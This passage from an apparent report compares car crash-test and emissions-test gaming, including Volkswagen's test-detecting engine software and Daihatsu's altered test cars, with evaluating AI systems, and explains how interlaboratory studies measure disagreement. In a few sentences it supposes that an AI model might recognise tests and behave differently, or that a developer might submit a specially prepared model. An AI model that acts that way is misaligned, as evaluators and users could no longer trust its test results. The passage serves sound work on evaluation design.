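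*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) used Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from 1994 to 2000. For each star level, it divided the number of drivers severely or fatally injured in the rated cars by the number in the other cars. The ratio was 0.92 for two-star cars (135/146), 0.61 for three-star cars (127/208) and 0.65 for four-star cars (31/48).

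Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. Some of that advantage came from weight, because the three-star cars were about 150 kg heavier on average than the cars they hit. After adjusting for weight, the relative risk was 0.89 for two stars, 0.75 for three and 0.70 for four, so the risk in a four-star car was about 21% lower than in a two-star car. There was no clear benefit for minor injuries, which traditionally included neck injuries, even though some of those cause lasting harm.

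*Developments in car crash safety* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, 2019) analysed 202,360 Swedish two-car crashes. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 40% lower. The estimate for deaths is less certain, with a margin of 16 percentage points either way.

IIHS reported a bigger difference for its original frontal test. When two vehicles of similar type hit head-on, drivers of vehicles rated good were about 74% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor, according to its *Test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes*. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports that the trend was clear but not uniform across vehicle groups, and not always statistically significant.

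### Ten years of side crashes

The best-known result concerns the IIHS side test. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, examined American crashes from 2000 to 2009. They divided the cars into 72 groups, each made up of model years of one car that shared a rating. Every car had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so comparing the groups shows what a better rating added beyond the airbags.

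The researchers counted deaths in NHTSA's records and estimated the number of left-side crashes from a national sample of police reports. They recalculated each rating without the back-seat dummy, since they were studying drivers. The last column below adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

| Driver rating | Driver deaths | Deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Adjusted risk compared with "poor" |
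|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | – |

The overall rating combines measurements of the car's structure with readings from the dummy's head, torso and legs. When Teoh and Lund analysed these together, only the structure rating significantly predicted deaths. A strong passenger compartment should also help in crashes that IIHS did not stage, and the data fit this. Per registered vehicle, good-rated models had 57% fewer deaths than poor-rated ones in frontal crashes and 65% fewer in rear crashes. If stronger structures were the reason, repairs made for a published test also fixed many untested faults, and announcing a test works best when that happens.

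But good-rated vehicles also had 65% fewer deaths in rear crashes, so something other than side protection may explain part of the difference. Perhaps careful people bought those cars, or the cars were better in ways unrelated to the side test. Teoh and Lund replied that death rates followed the order of the ratings less closely in other kinds of crash. Deaths among people sitting on the struck side were 68% lower in good-rated vehicles. If careful buyers and other improvements accounted for the whole 57% difference in frontal crashes, and had the same effect in side crashes, side protection would account for a reduction of only roughly 26%. That estimate is probably too low, because stronger structures do help in frontal crashes.

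### What these comparisons cannot rule out

Counting deaths per crash instead of per registered car removes much of the difference between careful and reckless drivers, but not all of it, since reckless drivers may also have more violent crashes. Age and sex only partly predict how people drive. Teoh and Lund acknowledged these limits. They worked for IIHS, which designed the test and paid for the study.

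The effect of the tests is harder to separate from general progress in car safety. Kullgren and colleagues found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 58% lower in cars launched in 2015–2018 than in those launched in 1980–1984. Ratings rose during much of the same period, so a highly rated car is often newer and has many other improvements. Lie and Tingvall pointed out that companies with high safety standards tend to do well in the tests anyway. A car designed only for the tests might get the same star rating but protect people less.

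The evidence that publishing the scores made cars safer is weaker than the evidence that the scores tracked the risk of death. In 1979 fewer than a quarter of cars could meet the legal injury limits at 35 mph, and by 1986–1991 more than 60% could. In 241 head-on collisions between cars from 1979–1982 and cars from 1983–1991, Kahane found a 22% lower risk of death in the newer cars. The timing is consistent with publication having helped, but the government was also starting to require airbags or automatic belts. GAO thought it reasonable to conclude that carmakers' efforts to score well had improved protection, but could not say by how much. For side crashes, Teoh and Lund noted that carmakers had promised to install head airbags and that new federal rules were on the way.

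### How the side test stopped separating cars

In 2003, the side test's first year, 17% of the vehicles that IIHS tested earned a good rating. By 2007 more than half did, and in 2010 all of them did. *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts* (Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez, 2015) reports that 93% of 2012–2014 models had good ratings. With so many cars rated good, buyers could learn almost nothing from the rating about which one to choose.

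Side crashes still accounted for 23% of deaths among people in passenger vehicles in 2019, down from 27% in 2009. The number of side-crash deaths could have fallen even if their share had stayed the same, as long as frontal deaths fell at the same rate. But the remaining deaths gave IIHS a reason to look for what its test was missing. Brumbelow and colleagues studied crashes that seriously injured people in good-rated cars, and Mueller's research became the basis for a new test.

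IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reported the first results. The new barrier weighed 4,200 pounds, close to the weight of a modern midsize SUV, and moved at 37 mph. The greater weight and speed raised the crash energy by 82%. IIHS also redesigned the front of the barrier to behave more like a real SUV. It then tested 20 small SUVs, all of which had earned good ratings in the old test.

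| Rating | Old side test | New side test |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 9 |
| Marginal | 0 | 8 |
| Poor | 0 | 2 |

These results show that 20 cars with the same rating offered very different protection at a higher speed. They don't mean that the old ratings were false, because a much harder crash would lower any car's scores. The Honda HR-V did worst structurally. Its B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, began to tear away from the frame, and the side of the car crushed inward almost to the middle of the driver's seat. Other models had different weaknesses, such as inadequate head airbags in the Nissan Rogue and high readings at the driver's pelvis in the Toyota RAV4.

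Some of the poor results may reflect a mild form of teaching to the test. To rate a car's structure in the old test, IIHS measured how far the B-pillar moved inward. The new barrier bends around the pillar, as the fronts of SUVs and pickups do, and pushes in the doors on either side. A car with a strong pillar and weaker doors could therefore do well in the old test and badly in the new one. The results can't show whether carmakers neglected the doors because of the old test or had never reinforced them much.

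Several months after IIHS introduced its tougher side-impact test, more than half of the midsize SUVs it tested earned good ratings. Consumer Reports' *Midsized SUVs Do Well in Tougher IIHS Side Impact Testing* noted that carmakers had designed these SUVs before the new test existed. Several months is too little time to redesign a car, so the models with good ratings probably already had strength that the old test did not measure.

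IIHS published ratings from the old and new tests side by side and planned to keep the old one as the requirement for its safety awards until 2023. This let buyers compare new cars with older ones and gave carmakers time to adapt. Evidence about deaths takes longer to collect. Teoh and Lund's study appeared eight years after the original side test began.

### When the testers changed their tests

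IIHS ran its side test for 18 years before introducing a harder successor. Similarly, in 2012, 17 years after its frontal test began, IIHS added a "small overlap" test, in which the barrier hits only the outer edge of the car's front. According to eDriving, a driver-safety company, IIHS did this because people were still dying in frontal crashes even though virtually all vehicles had good ratings in the older test. At first IIHS ran the new test only on the driver's side, and some carmakers exploited this gap.

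Drivers of vehicles rated good in the small overlap test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 74% for the older test, which came from head-on crashes between similar vehicles. Still, gains should get smaller once carmakers have fixed the worst weaknesses.

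Euro NCAP has revised its tests more often and in smaller steps. It added a side-impact pole test in 2000 and rear-end tests in 2009, and has gradually tightened its ratings since 2012. About 75% of the cars it tested in 2019 still got five stars, according to Euro NCAP's *The Year in Numbers* (2020), but they needed much of the latest crash-avoidance technology to do so. Frequent revision keeps a rating demanding, but it makes five-star ratings from different years, such as 2009 and 2019, hard to compare.

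NHTSA, which had started crash-test ratings, fell behind. Claybrook called the years after 1980 "hollow ones", because the agency added no new kinds of test until it introduced side ratings in 1997. Congress ordered a rollover test in 2000, after hundreds of people had died in Ford Explorers with defective tyres. NHTSA announced further upgrades in 2015 but had not adopted them four years later.

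By 2019, most cars were getting the same number of stars, a problem the Consumer Federation of America (2019) called "starflation". The frontal crash test was still run at 35 mph, a speed chosen 40 years earlier to show which cars could do better than the 30 mph requirement. The federation suggested that each carmaker instead publish the highest speed at which its car could pass. Such a score has no fixed maximum, like the time attackers need to break an AI model.

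## Cars and engines designed around the test

The car industry has well-documented cases of all three ways to pass a test without deserving to: narrow improvement, a special specimen and test recognition. Several carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crashed. Daihatsu altered cars before crash-testing them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. These practices continued for years in an industry where higher crash ratings have been associated with fewer deaths.

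### The side that IIHS did not crash

In the small overlap test, introduced in 2012, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the driver's-side quarter of its front, as it might hit a tree or a utility pole. The barrier misses most of the structure that absorbs an ordinary frontal crash, and at first most car models earned poor or marginal ratings.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned good ratings. The most common change was strengthening the passenger compartment, which might take only a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness.

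IIHS tested whether front passengers had benefited too by crashing seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings, on the passenger's side. The ratings below are provisional because IIHS had no official passenger-side programme at the time.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Inward crush compared with driver's side | Sides visibly different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more | No |
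| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually the same | No |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more | No |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more | No |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more | No |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more | Yes |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more | Yes |

The RAV4's door opened, which in a real crash could let a passenger be thrown from the car. The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off completely.

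Some of the lower ratings had innocent explanations. The Encore was equally strong on both sides and lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between crashes. Cars are also naturally a little stronger on the driver's side, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals help to brace it. The other four of the seven cars had a clearly weaker untested side.

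A visual inspection would have identified only two of those four cars. When engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, and IIHS suspected that their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side. IIHS concluded that it could not rely on inspection and had to crash the cars.

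David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. That order was sensible because the passenger seat is often empty, but IIHS had expected carmakers to fix the passenger's side eventually, and four years later several had not. In 2014, more than 1,600 people in the right front seat died in frontal crashes of all kinds.

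IIHS also crashed the passenger's side of two of these SUVs, the CR-V and the RAV4, in its older moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned good ratings. Becky Mueller, who led the study, was not surprised. Many models are designed for sale around the world, and testers in right-hand-drive countries run the moderate overlap test on the right side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to make both sides equally strong.

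Two cars are weak evidence for that explanation, but the RAV4 is a striking example because the same side of the same model did well in one test and had the worst result in the other. If the explanation is right, testers in different countries can use the same method with different details to give carmakers less reason to improve only what one test measures. AI regulators could do this by agreeing on how to run and score attacks, with each regulator choosing its own.

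### After IIHS began to rate the passenger's side

IIHS published its first official passenger-side ratings in October 2017, 16 months after its warning. The 13 midsize cars it rated all had good driver-side ratings. On the passenger side, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a poor or marginal structure. The main weakness was now the airbags, which protected the passenger's head inconsistently in five cars.

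These were newer cars of a different type, so the contrast with the seven SUVs is weak evidence of what the ratings achieved. Sixteen months is also a short time to redesign a car's structure. Mueller still thought some manufacturers had heeded the warning, because many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed to do well in both the IIHS test and a federal test then under consideration.

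Results for small SUVs are easier to compare. One of seven earned a good passenger-side rating in 2016. In April 2018, five of seven newly rated models did, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018).

IIHS also tied the rating to its safety awards. For 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the top award, and for 2019 it needed a good one. According to IIHS's *Challenge accepted* (2018), 30 models had met the new requirements by December 2018, and four others had missed the top award only because of their passenger-side results.

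IIHS didn't have time to crash every car it wanted to rate, so it accepted manufacturers' own video and data for the passenger-side test if the car already had a good driver-side rating, and it planned occasional audits. This saved time, but it meant the manufacturer both prepared the car and ran the test.

### Daihatsu's altered test cars

After an internal report in April 2023, Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, confirmed that it had improperly modified the inner lining of the front doors for side-collision tests on four models (Daihatsu, 2023). Two of the models were already in production, and Daihatsu had sold 88,123 of them. The test cars had a notch in the door trim that the cars sold to customers lacked (Claims Journal, 2023). The notch reduced the risk that the trim would break with a sharp edge and injure the occupant when the side airbag inflated.

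Daihatsu crashed the cars again with the proper parts and reported that they met the regulations. But a search of its other certification work soon turned up an improper side-impact pole test of the Toyota Raize hybrid.

After months examining the company's records, an independent committee reported 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test in December 2023, bringing the total affected to 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Daihatsu had tested the airbags of several models with a different control unit from the one in the mass-produced car. Other irregularities involved false test results rather than specially prepared cars or parts. Fortune (2023) reported that the earliest irregularities dated from 1989 and that they became more common from 2014.

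Inspectors from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, visited Daihatsu between 21 December and 9 January. They confirmed 142 irregularities that the company had reported for the Japanese market and found 14 more that the committee had missed, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024). Nine of the 14 involved improperly altered test cars, and the other five the wrong test equipment. The ministry revoked its approval of three truck models whose airbags Daihatsu had tested without mass-produced parts.

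By June 2024 the ministry had checked 45 models and four engines, and 42 of the models and all the engines still met the standards, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について* (2024). The other three models, all trucks, failed the standard for fuel leaks in a rear collision. Daihatsu's *Regarding the publication of the verification results of standard conformity* attributed this to a separate fault found during the checks, a battery mounting that could come loose. According to Toyota, Daihatsu also recalled 34,594 cars of another model, the Pixis Joy, because all the doors could lock in a side collision and delay a rescue.

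A carmaker may have reason to falsify a test even if the car would have passed it. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, blamed "intense pressure to pass crash tests on their first attempt", according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. A failed test meant destroying another car, and development schedules were tight. Suppose that a sound design passes any one crash test nine times out of ten because crashes vary a little. If approval takes ten tests, the chance of passing them all at the first attempt is about 35%. Even engineers who believe that the car is safe might then doctor the specimen to avoid delays.

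The later checks don't excuse the practice. Customers had relied on certificates that didn't apply to the cars they bought, and until the checks were complete, nobody outside the company had good evidence that the cars were safe.

Crashing ordinary production cars would also have been a poor way to discover the cheating, since most of them would have passed. Inspectors needed to compare the tested car with the car on sale, or to hear from somebody who had seen the difference. An insider eventually spoke up, about 34 years after the earliest irregularity. Similarly, testing the version of an AI model that customers get might not reveal that the developer had submitted a specially prepared one, if both met the pass mark.

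In 2024 Toyota reported six kinds of irregular test, and it later disclosed that the ministry's inspectors had found eight more cases. In frontal crash tests of two models, a timer set off the airbags. In pedestrian-protection tests, the company used measurements from one side of a car for both sides. For other tests, it reused a bumper from an earlier test or fitted parts that differed from production parts.

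### How Volkswagen's engines recognized the test

In an official emissions test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The main American test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 mph. Regulators publish these details so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly, but *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that a manufacturer can also program them into the engine's computer.

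Volkswagen began designing diesel engines around the emissions test in 2006. The United States was about to enforce a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that diesel engines produce in large amounts. Volkswagen admitted in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that its supervisors had realized they could not meet the limit with a diesel car that enough Americans would want to buy. Engineers adapted software from Audi, another company in the group, so that the engine would run in one mode during the test and another on the road. Some employees objected. In November 2006 a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

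Contag and colleagues reconstructed the method from the engine software and its technical documents:

1. When the engine started, the software selected the clean test mode if the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil and the air pressure were within certain limits. Those limits were so wide that ordinary driving usually met them too.
2. The software measured the time since the car had first exceeded a set speed and the distance it had covered.
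3. It compared these figures with several pairs of curves. Each pair gave the least and greatest distance that a car could have covered at each moment of a known test.
4. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves at some point, the software switched to road mode, which allowed more pollution.

A driver doing 65 mph on a motorway would cover 11 miles in about ten minutes. The American test takes 31 minutes to cover that distance, so the software could soon rule out that test. A car in the laboratory would stay between the curves and remain in the clean mode. The number of pairs of curves grew from five in 2007 to seven and later ten.

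The method deliberately favored test mode, because an engine that failed to run in test mode during a test could have exposed the fraud. If the engine stayed in test mode on the road by mistake, Volkswagen still passed the test. But test mode put more stress on the exhaust system, and in 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode.

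They decided to start the engine in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. In the code that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second ruled out certain tests. A senior supervisor approved the check in April 2013. Volkswagen later added it to cars already on the road during maintenance and told the owners the update was an improvement.

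Engineers had used simpler tricks before. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines polluted more when the air conditioning was on, which it never was during the official test. Contag and colleagues also found software in the Fiat 500X that relied on a timer. Because emissions tests are short, an engine can pass by running cleanly for only about as long as a test lasts.

### How road measurements exposed Volkswagen

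The measurements that exposed Volkswagen came from a small university project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to know how much diesel cars polluted in everyday American driving. West Virginia University received the first enquiry in November 2012, and the award for the project was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

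For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. They reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. WVU Today (2015) confirmed that both were Volkswagens. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

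The two Volkswagens also took the official test in the California regulator's laboratory and emitted roughly half the limit or less, so a fault in the cars was unlikely to explain their higher emissions on the road. Cold engines could not explain the gap either, because the road measurements began with warm engines, which normally pollute less.

The team drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 km, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But on flat stretches at a steady speed, the car met the limit. Researchers who had measured only under those conditions might have concluded that it was clean.

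Thompson and colleagues showed that the cars behaved differently on the road but did not show why, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. When California's regulator asked about the difference, the employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The regulator did more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. American regulators also threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models.

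In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. The company formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made it public on 18 September. The announcement came about nine years after engineers designed the software and 18 months after the company received the road results. By then the Volkswagen group had sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States.

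### What real-driving tests changed

European officials were interested in road measurements before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Some of the data came from members of a European working group that was preparing to add real-driving tests to the approval of new models. Manufacturers would then no longer be able to get a diesel approved on laboratory results alone.

After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models under real-world conditions. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan account. Other carmakers had not concealed their software as Volkswagen had, and said the law allowed them to reduce emissions controls under some conditions, such as when a car climbs a mountain. The real-world tests therefore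 showed that the problem went beyond one company's fraud, because the laboratory test and the exemptions together let most diesels pollute far more than the limit.

Within about a week of the announcement, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to find hidden software that recognizes when a vehicle is being tested, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

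Inspecting the software is another option. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for Volkswagen's comparison of time and distance. It successfully analysed 924 versions, in less than two minutes each on average, and found the comparison in 406 of them, though some of those had the feature switched off. The program was fast because the researchers already knew what to look for, and it was not designed to catch a simple timer like Fiat's. If an AI model also recognizes tests, its developer can't find that behaviour by searching for a few lines of code.

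### Choosing a second test

The West Virginia team probably didn't need much luck to find a huge fraud with three cars. If about 90% of diesel models exceed the limit on the road, as the European governments later found, three models chosen at random will include at least one offender 99.9% of the time. If only one model in ten were an offender, the chance would be 27%. European and American diesels differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small check can cheaply reveal a problem many manufacturers share and can't be relied on to catch a lone cheat.

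Repeating the original tests would not have exposed the problem, because a Volkswagen on rollers or a RAV4 crashed on the driver's side would have done well in any laboratory. A second test has to change a condition that the manufacturer relied on, preferably one that makes little difference to a product that deserves its score.

Most changes in test conditions make at least some difference. The CR-V crushed slightly more on the passenger's side, and the third diesel car exceeded the limit in the mountains. Testers therefore need to know how much honest products vary before they treat a gap as evidence of gaming. IIHS could recognize the RAV4's 13 inches as abnormal partly because other cars had differed so little.

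Somebody must also be able to demand an explanation. The university researchers measured an enormous gap, but Volkswagen confessed only after regulators threatened to keep its new models off the market.

Once testers announce that they will repeat a second test, manufacturers can prepare for it too. Carmakers now design for the passenger-side crash as well. An AI regulator that wanted to keep finding narrow improvements could publish its main protocol and reserve part of its testing budget for unannounced changes, chosen afresh each time.

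## How materials tests became standards and how laboratories check that they agree

Honest laboratories can get different results even from identical products. Engineers who test steel, cement and other materials have a routine way to measure how much laboratories disagree. It grew out of nineteenth-century disputes over results between buyers and makers who had tested the same material differently.

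### Rails that lasted eight months or ten years

In 1877 the Pennsylvania Railroad wanted to know why it had to replace one steel rail after perhaps eight months while another lasted ten years, as the chemist Charles Dudley explained in *The Chemical Composition and Physical Properties of Steel Rails*. Dudley, who led the investigation, concluded that mild steel outlasted hard steel and proposed a formula for the railroad's suppliers. Steelmakers disputed the finding and complained that the formula would raise their costs. According to ASTM International, the standards body Dudley later helped to found, steelmakers often told railways to take the rails on offer or go without.

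Each mill tested its steel in its own way, and the few written specifications each covered only a single order. Suppliers resisted common tests because they expected customers to use them as grounds for rejecting goods. Some producers proposed abolishing inspection and testing, as Dudley reported in *The Making of Specifications for Structural Materials* in 1893.

Chemical analysis didn't settle the disputes, because chemists disagreed too. Kent, in *Manganese Determinations in Steel* (1882), described a public argument over whether anyone could trust analyses by ironworks' own chemists. To check directly whether chemists agreed, Stone offered part of the same sample of manganese-rich iron to anyone who wanted to analyse it. Eight chemists asked for some, and five had sent back results when Stone published *The Determination of Manganese in Spiegel* (1884).

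Dewey, in *The Actual Accuracy of Chemical Analysis* (1897), called the agreement between one chemist's repeated measurements "a delusion and a snare". A chemist with a faulty method can get the same wrong answer every time. Dewey therefore compared the results of several chemists working on the same sample. *Comparison of Methods for the Determination of Carbon and Phosphorus in Steel* (Juptner von Jonstorff, Blair and Dillner, 1905) still found different analysts' results "far from concordant".

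### Agreeing how to test before agreeing what to accept

Johann Bauschinger, a professor in Munich, organized the first broad attempt to make mechanical tests uniform. German cement makers had written testing rules in 1876, and German railway administrations had drafted others in 1879. In *Resolutions of the Conventions Held at Munich, Dresden, Berlin, and Vienna*, Bauschinger saw two faults in these rules. Each set came from only one side of the market, so the other side suspected bias. Both sets also mixed test methods with requirements for the material.

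The 1884 conference in Munich included all the technical professions and dealt only with methods. Its resolutions were not binding, and later conferences could reopen them. Questions the delegates couldn't settle went to a committee, which reported to the next conference. By the fourth conference, in Vienna in 1893, delegates had come from ten countries.

Among other things, they agreed on the shape of the specimen. In a tension test, a machine pulls a metal bar until it breaks, and the laboratory measures how much the bar has stretched. Suppose a bar stretches by 20% along its whole length and by another 10 mm at the narrow waist that forms just before it breaks. A laboratory that measures a section originally 200 mm long, including the waist, will report 25%, while one that measures a 100 mm section will report 30%. If the buyer requires at least 28%, the steel fails in the first laboratory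 and passes in the second.

The conferences removed this difference by tying the measured length to the thickness of the bar:

test length = 11.3 × √(area of the bar's cross-section)

A round bar 20 mm thick therefore has a test length of 200 mm, and one 10 mm thick has a test length of 100 mm. The thinner bar also forms a smaller waist, so the percentages are comparable.

The delegates also required machines to pull without jerks and let the bar align itself so that the force spread evenly. For impact tests, in which a falling hammer strikes a rail or an axle, the hammer normally had to weigh 1,000 kg and the anvil at least ten times as much. Laboratories were to reject any machine that lost more than 2% of its useful work to friction.

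When the evidence was too weak to justify a rule, the delegates often asked laboratories to report what they did instead. They could not agree on the best shape for the supports under a rail in an impact test, so they asked laboratories to describe the supports they used. They declined to fix a speed for stretching metal because experiments had not shown that the main construction materials needed one. An AI protocol could also require testers to report a setting, such as the number of attempts per attack goal, before anyone knows which value to prescribe.

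Agreed limits for acceptance came later, mainly from the Americans. Seventy members of the International Association for Testing Materials, which continued the work on common methods, met in Philadelphia on 16 June 1898 to form an American section. *The Standardization of Specifications for Iron and Steel* (Webster and Marburg, 1905) reports that a committee of 34 wrote ten specifications for iron and steel, covering products such as rails, axles and bridge steel, and that the members adopted them by postal ballot in August 1901. A specification sets out the properties a material must have to be accepted, as well as how to test it.

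The international association preferred to stay with test methods. *125 Years of ASTM International* (Ervin, 2023) gives this as the reason the Americans left in 1902 to form their own society, with Dudley as its first president. The two groups had also argued about who controlled the size of the American steel committee. To prevent the one-sidedness of the early German rules, the new society barred suppliers from outnumbering buyers on a committee or chairing it, and from 1908 it required a two-thirds majority in committee before a specification went to the full membership.

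Seventeen years passed between the Munich conference and the American specifications, but that doesn't prove that methods have to come first. Buyers were writing limits into their own contracts all along, and the Americans left partly because they found methods alone insufficient. Still, a limit of 28% stretch means little until both sides measure stretch in the same way. Even with a shared method, somebody has to choose the limit. Unwin's engineering textbook *The Testing of Materials of Construction* (1888) described commercial tests as checks against "more or less arbitrarily chosen standards of quality".

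### How an interlaboratory study works

Two laboratories that follow the same written method will still get somewhat different results. An interlaboratory study measures how different. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Conducting an Interlaboratory Study* (2023), known as E691, describes the steps:

1. The organizers deliberately vary conditions such as the laboratory's temperature to find out which ones affect the result. The written method then controls those conditions.
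2. They recruit laboratories, ideally 30 or more. The final figures must rest on at least six, so a study should start with eight or more in case some drop out. These should be ordinary qualified laboratories rather than the best ones, since ordinary laboratories will run the test in practice.
3. The laboratories practise. Many past studies "turned out to be essentially worthless" because the participants didn't know the method well enough.
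4. The organizers choose at least three materials, divide each into samples that are as alike as possible, and assign the samples to laboratories at random.
5. Each laboratory tests each material several times, usually three or four, with the same operator and equipment and within a short period.
6. The organizers investigate any results that look out of line, then calculate how much of the spread arose within laboratories and how much between them.

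The last step uses variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If each laboratory repeats the test n times,

within-laboratory variance = average of the laboratories' own variances

between-laboratory variance = variance of the laboratories' averages − (within-laboratory variance / n)

total variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

The subtraction is necessary because the averages would differ a little even if all the laboratories worked identically. If it gives a negative number, the organizers use zero.

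The repeatability standard deviation is the square root of the within-laboratory variance, and the reproducibility standard deviation is the square root of the total variance. The repeatability and reproducibility limits are about 2.8 times these standard deviations. About 95% of the time, two results for the same material should differ by less than the repeatability limit if they come from one laboratory, and by less than the reproducibility limit if they come from two. The factor of 2.8 is 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95%, times the square root of 2, because both results vary.

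ASTM's worked example shows why step 6 includes an investigation. Eight laboratories measured glucose in blood serum, three times at each of five concentrations. At one concentration, a laboratory reported 138.50, 148.30 and 135.69, while the other laboratories' results all lay between about 131 and 137.5. The corrected statistics fit a second result of 138.30 instead of 148.30, so somebody probably got one digit wrong. The error raised the reproducibility standard deviation from 2.15 to 3.48.

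### Two chatbots that the scores cannot rank

The same method would work for an attack success rate. E691 covers tests that produce a single number, and it allows laboratories to score yes-or-no outcomes as ones and zeros and average them. Every laboratory would need to follow a written procedure and test the same version of the model with the same safeguards, so the method could not be used for exploratory testing. Government AI institutes have already run joint tests that compare how different teams test the same model.

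Suppose six laboratories use the same protocol to attack the same bookshop chatbot, and count how many of 100 book endings the chatbot leaks. Each laboratory runs the whole test twice. The numbers are invented.

| Laboratory | First test | Second test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 42 | 40 |
| B | 45 | 47 | 46 |
| C | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| D | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| E | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| F | 37 | 39 | 38 |

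The variance within a laboratory is 8 for A and D and 2 for the others, for an average of 4. The variance of the six laboratory averages is 40. Subtracting 4/2 leaves a between-laboratory variance of 38, so the total variance is 42. The repeatability standard deviation is 2 and the reproducibility standard deviation is about 6.5. The repeatability limit is 5.6 endings, and the reproducibility limit is about 18.

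Now a buyer compares two other chatbots. Laboratory B tested the first and found 47 leaks, while laboratory C tested the second and found 35. The difference of 12 is well below the reproducibility limit of 18, and in the study B and C reported these same counts for a single chatbot. The results therefore don't show which chatbot is safer, although the second could still turn out to be.

The buyer could have one laboratory test both chatbots. A difference of 12 would then be more than twice the repeatability limit, and it would probably be real if the laboratory's habits affected both chatbots equally. They would not if the judge program misread one chatbot's style of reply.

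If B and C repeated their tests many times, the limit would fall only from about 18 to 17. Repetition averages out the variation within a laboratory, but the variance of 38 between laboratories would remain. B's attackers might be more skilled, for example, or C's judge might be stricter.

A pass mark makes the disagreement more serious. If a regulator allowed at most 40 leaks, this chatbot would pass 5 of the 12 tests in the table and fail 7. It would pass both times at C and F and fail both times at B, D and E. A developer who could choose the laboratory would soon learn to choose C or F.

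Six laboratories are also too few to estimate the limit well. Murphy (2016), a statistician who chaired the ASTM subcommittee on evaluating test methods, calculated that with six laboratories, the true reproducibility standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 245% of the estimate. In the chatbot example, the limit could be anywhere from 11 to 44 endings. With 30 laboratories, the range narrows to 80% to 134% of the estimate, or about 15 to 24 endings.

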